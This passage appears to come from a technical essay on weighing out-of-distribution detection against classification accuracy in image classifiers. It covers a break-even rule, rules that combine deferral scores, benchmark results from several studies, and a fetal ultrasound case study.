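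The break-even rule weights gains in detection by *p*, the fraction of inputs that are OOD, and losses in accuracy by 1 − *p*. The ratio of the first weight to the second is 1 for the FashionMNIST mixture and 2.6 for the CIFAR-10 one, but only about 0.01 for a system in which 1% of inputs are OOD. For such a system, the mixed test sets overstate the value of detection by a factor of roughly 100 to 260. Scoring on them also counts an accepted OOD input as no worse than an ordinary error, which could understate the value of detection, but hardly by that much in most applications.

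Other benchmarks have the same problem. OOD images often make up more than half of the images in the OpenOOD datasets. Franc and colleagues call this share unrealistically high and chose measures that do not depend on it.

### Rejecting mistakes and unfamiliar inputs together

A system that defers both its likely mistakes and unfamiliar inputs doesn't need to tell them apart. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, define this joint task and show that it changes which detectors perform well. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and measured how well each detector's score separated correctly classified in-distribution images from misclassified ones and from images in nine out-of-distribution datasets.

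| Score | AUROC, right against wrong ID predictions | AUROC, right ID predictions against OOD (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.901 | 0.918 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 |
| ViM (combines energy with unusual features) | 0.806 | 0.923 |

Energy and ViM do slightly better than softmax confidence in the OOD column. But the network misclassified 19% of ID images, so if 10% of all inputs were OOD, another 17% would be ID images it misclassified. Weighting the two columns by these shares gives an AUROC of 0.906 for softmax confidence and 0.857 for energy.

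Xia and Bouganis also looked at why energy does well in standard OOD tests. With nature photographs as the OOD set, energy was no better than softmax confidence at separating the photographs from correctly classified images. Its advantage came from scoring the network's mistakes closer to its right answers, so fewer mistakes looked like OOD inputs. This improves results on an ordinary OOD benchmark, but a system that uses energy to defer uncertain cases would defer fewer of those mistakes.

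Franc and colleagues worked out the best possible rule for the joint task, and so did Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. With the costs used here, the system should defer an input *x* if

c_e × r(x) + (c_o − c_r) × [p/(1 − p)] × g(x) > c_r

Here r(x) is the probability that the prediction is wrong if *x* is an ID input, and g(x) is how much more likely *x* is under the OOD source than under the ID source. The left side is a weighted sum of a misclassification score and an OOD score.

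With c_e = 1, c_r = 0.1, c_o = 10 and 1% OOD inputs, the weight on g(x) is 0.1. The system should then defer an input with a 2% risk of error if g(x) is above 0.8, and one with an 8% risk if g(x) is above 0.2. With no OOD inputs, the weight is zero, and the system defers every input with a risk of error above 10%.

The classifier in this ideal solution is the most accurate one possible, so in theory nobody has to give up accuracy, because the rejection rule can handle all the detection. The proof assumes full knowledge of both sources, which real developers do not have, and a detector that relies on a network's features can fail if those features have collapsed. Still, the result is a good reason to try adding a separate score before replacing the classifier.

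Softmax confidence alone can be arbitrarily far from the best rule for choosing which inputs to defer. Suppose a network knows only cats and dogs, and one picture is 80% likely to show a fox, 19% a cat and 1% a dog. An ideal cat-or-dog network would label it a cat with 95% confidence, because it compares only the 19% with the 1%. A second picture is certainly not a fox, and is 70% likely to show a cat and 30% a dog. Deferring the least confident prediction first would mean deferring the second picture before the first, even though the first is probably a fox.

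Several methods combine two scores without changing the classifier. Xia and Bouganis multiply the softmax uncertainty by a factor that depends on a second score *s*, with mean μ and standard deviation σ on ID inputs:

(1 − confidence) × [1 + exp(−(s − μ)/σ − 3)]

For a typical ID input the factor is 1.05, so the ranking barely changes. For an input whose second score is six standard deviations below the mean, the factor is 21, and a prediction with 99% confidence ranks about as uncertain as one with 80% confidence on a typical ID input. Using softmax entropy instead of confidence, together with a second score for unusual features, raised the average AUROC against OOD images from 0.918 to 0.934 and reduced the ability to separate right from wrong predictions by less than 0.002.

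Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the best rule adds the two scores instead of multiplying them, and they built a detector that does this. On ImageNet, with half the test inputs OOD and an accepted OOD input weighted three times as heavily as an ID error, the detector lowered the area under the joint risk curve on five of eight OOD sets. On a set of celebrity faces, the area fell from 0.241 for softmax confidence to 0.145, but on ImageNet-O it rose from 0.325 to 0.378. The OOD score can still be poor even when the two scores are combined correctly.

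The gain can also be tiny. On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, Franc and colleagues combined nearest-neighbour distance with softmax confidence and accepted 80% of ID images. The error rate on those images was 0.65%, compared with 0.68% for softmax confidence alone, a difference of about two images in 8,000. The combination kept the higher AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance, 0.896 against 0.871 for softmax confidence, and did not reduce test accuracy. However, choosing the weight for each score this way requires some OOD examples.

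### When the test includes other failures

A deployed classifier can fail on unfamiliar classes, but also on blurred pictures, or on a breed of ape that it has never seen but should still recognise as an ape. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tests uncertainty scores on all of these with FD-Shifts, a benchmark of six datasets that include tissue images and wildlife camera photographs. It compares methods by AURC, which depends on both accuracy and the quality of the ranking.

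None of the published methods beat the softmax baseline on every test set and shift. Plain softmax confidence, or the same score averaged over MC Dropout passes, was best or close to best on every ordinary test set and every shift except new classes. On a vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance did better than softmax confidence when some SVHN digits were held out as new classes (AURC 0.124 versus 0.147, where lower is better), but worse on unfamiliar kinds of the known CIFAR-100 categories (0.158 versus 0.070).

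Jaeger and colleagues also warn that a method can seem better at catching mistakes because it makes more of them. Suppose one classifier makes 50 subtle mistakes and has a misclassification AUROC of 0.80. A second makes the same 50 mistakes plus 50 blatant ones, which it ranks as its most uncertain predictions. The second has a higher AUROC, 0.90, but is no better than the first at any level of coverage. A higher misclassification AUROC therefore doesn't show that a method has made up for its lower accuracy, because the extra mistakes may themselves have raised the score.

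They also compared MC Dropout with ConfidNet, a network that learns to predict the probability of the true class. ConfidNet was better at ranking its own mistakes below its correct predictions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but training with dropout made the MC Dropout classifier more accurate. MC Dropout had the lower (better) AURC on both datasets, by a clear margin on CIFAR-100 (0.067 against 0.073) and a very small one on CIFAR-10.

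FD-Shifts is less helpful for choosing between detection of new classes and accuracy on known ones, because its new-class tests exclude the classifier's mistakes on known classes so that they don't affect the result. A system in use has to deal with new classes and those mistakes at the same time. Still, softmax confidence performed strongly, which suggests that a method tuned for unfamiliar classes may perform badly on more common failures.

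Some of the apparent weakness of softmax confidence comes from rounding. Computers usually store these numbers with 32 bits, and very high confidences round to exactly 1, which erases the ranking between them. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this lowered the misclassification AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. Using 64 bits for the logits restores the higher AUROC and leaves accuracy at 98.8%. Checking for this is sensible before giving up a percentage point of accuracy for better uncertainty estimates.

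### Fetal ultrasound

In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues tested directly whether the best OOD detector is also the best guide to deferral. They used about 9,000 ultrasound images of the fetal abdomen, brain, femur and thorax, and their main classifier identified which of these an image showed. They also trained networks to predict scanner type, image type and the mother's body mass index group, and took uncertainty scores from the networks for all four tasks. They trained 160 models in total, using eight uncertainty methods, including DUQ and DDU, with five seeds for each method on each task.

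With nearly all of the eight methods, networks trained to recognise the scanner were best at detecting images from another hospital and from African clinics with less advanced equipment. But when the researchers used the uncertainty scores to decide which images the main classifier should decline to classify, scores from the anatomy classifiers generally gave better results on the same two sets of images.

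This makes sense because an image from an unfamiliar scanner can still show a recognisable femur, and deferring it wastes a doctor's time if the classifier would have been right. The difference came mainly from what the networks had learned to classify rather than from the choice of uncertainty method, so it is only indirect evidence about trading accuracy for detection. OOD detection may still be useful for images of other parts of the anatomy, which belong to none of the four classes. The anatomy classifiers were the best detectors on one set of these images and came close to the scanner classifiers on another.

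The break-even rule can also apply to shifted images of known classes, but c_o must then be the average cost of accepting one. If a classifier is right on 80% of images from an unfamiliar scanner and a wrong answer costs 1, that average is 0.2. If deferring costs 0.1, each deferred image saves only 0.1 on average, and the break-even share in the ten-point example rises from 9.5% to 49%. Even an excellent detector of new scanners would then rarely justify a loss of accuracy. Wong and colleagues recommend judging systems that refer cases to doctors by how well they defer, and systems that monitor incoming data for changes by their OOD detection scores.

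### The case for accepting a loss

A less accurate model is easiest to justify when unfamiliar inputs are rare but accepting one can be disastrous. Suppose one scan in 500 shows a disease absent from the training data, and confidently clearing such a patient is 100 times as bad as an ordinary error. The break-even share in the ten-point example is then about 0.1%, half the actual share, so the less accurate model is the better choice, although a hospital comparing only test accuracy would choose the other.

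However, the owner of an accurate model can make it accept fewer OOD inputs by lowering the threshold. In the same example, a one-point increase in errors costs as much as deferring another 9.5% of ID inputs, since both cost 0.0095 per ID input. If the accurate model can match the other model's *f* by accepting 90% of ID inputs instead of 95%, keeping it and deferring more has the lower cost. The accurate model would probably have misclassified some of the extra deferred inputs, which reduces the cost of this option further.

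This works only if people have time for the extra cases. Filos and colleagues suggest using uncertainty to rank patients for review, so that a hospital can refer as many as its doctors can see. If those doctors have no spare time, each further referral delays another patient, and c_r is no longer a small constant. A model that detects unfamiliar inputs with few false alarms is then worth much more.

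### The case against

The rule depends on *p*, the share of OOD inputs, which developers often do not know. Xia and Bouganis note that developers can choose how to weigh the two kinds of mistake, but have no control over *p* and probably know very little about it.

But the decision depends only on whether *p* is above or below the break-even share. Labelling a random sample of 1,000 real inputs is often enough to tell. If none of them is OOD, the true share is very likely below 0.3%, and the accurate model is the better choice in both of the original examples. If 30 are, the share is probably between 2% and 4%, and the accurate model is still better if c_o is 1, but the other is better if c_o is 10. The sample has to include inputs that the system accepted, because those it deferred are not representative. It will also go out of date if, say, the hospital buys a new scanner.

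Franc and colleagues also offer a version of the problem that does not involve *p*, for users who cannot estimate it even roughly. The user sets a minimum for *b* and a maximum for *f*, then picks the system with the lowest *e* among those that meet both limits. A less accurate model can still be chosen, for instance if the more accurate one can meet the limit on *f* only by deferring too many ID inputs.

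The estimate of Δf is a more serious problem because it depends on which OOD set the developer uses. Xia and Bouganis set thresholds that accepted 95% of correctly classified ID images. At those thresholds, softmax confidence accepted 57% of random-noise images and ViM accepted 0.3%. On nature photographs, softmax confidence accepted 33% and ViM 57%. ViM was therefore 57 points better on the noise and 24 points worse on the photographs. Hofman and colleagues also caution that an AUROC for OOD detection reflects both the quality of the uncertainty measure and the particular kind of shift in the test.

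Developers can reduce this problem by testing on several OOD sets, preferably with images from the place where the system will run. Even then, the gain in detection is less certain than the loss of accuracy, because developers can measure the loss on representative ID data but have to guess which unfamiliar inputs the system will receive. This favours the more accurate model unless the gain is large on every plausible OOD set.

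The accurate model can also use a detector other than softmax confidence. A fair estimate of Δf compares the less accurate method with the accurate model plus its best post-hoc detector. If that detector provides eight of the ten points, Δf falls to two points and the break-even share rises from 9.5% to 35%, or from 1% to 4.6% if c_o is 10. Someone with enough compute to run several networks could use an ensemble instead, which usually improves accuracy as well.

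Detectors that leave accuracy unchanged are not always good enough. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure detected near-OOD images clearly better than nearest-neighbour distance did, but it lowered accuracy by about half a point. A developer who has suitable outliers and expects many near-OOD inputs could reasonably accept that loss.
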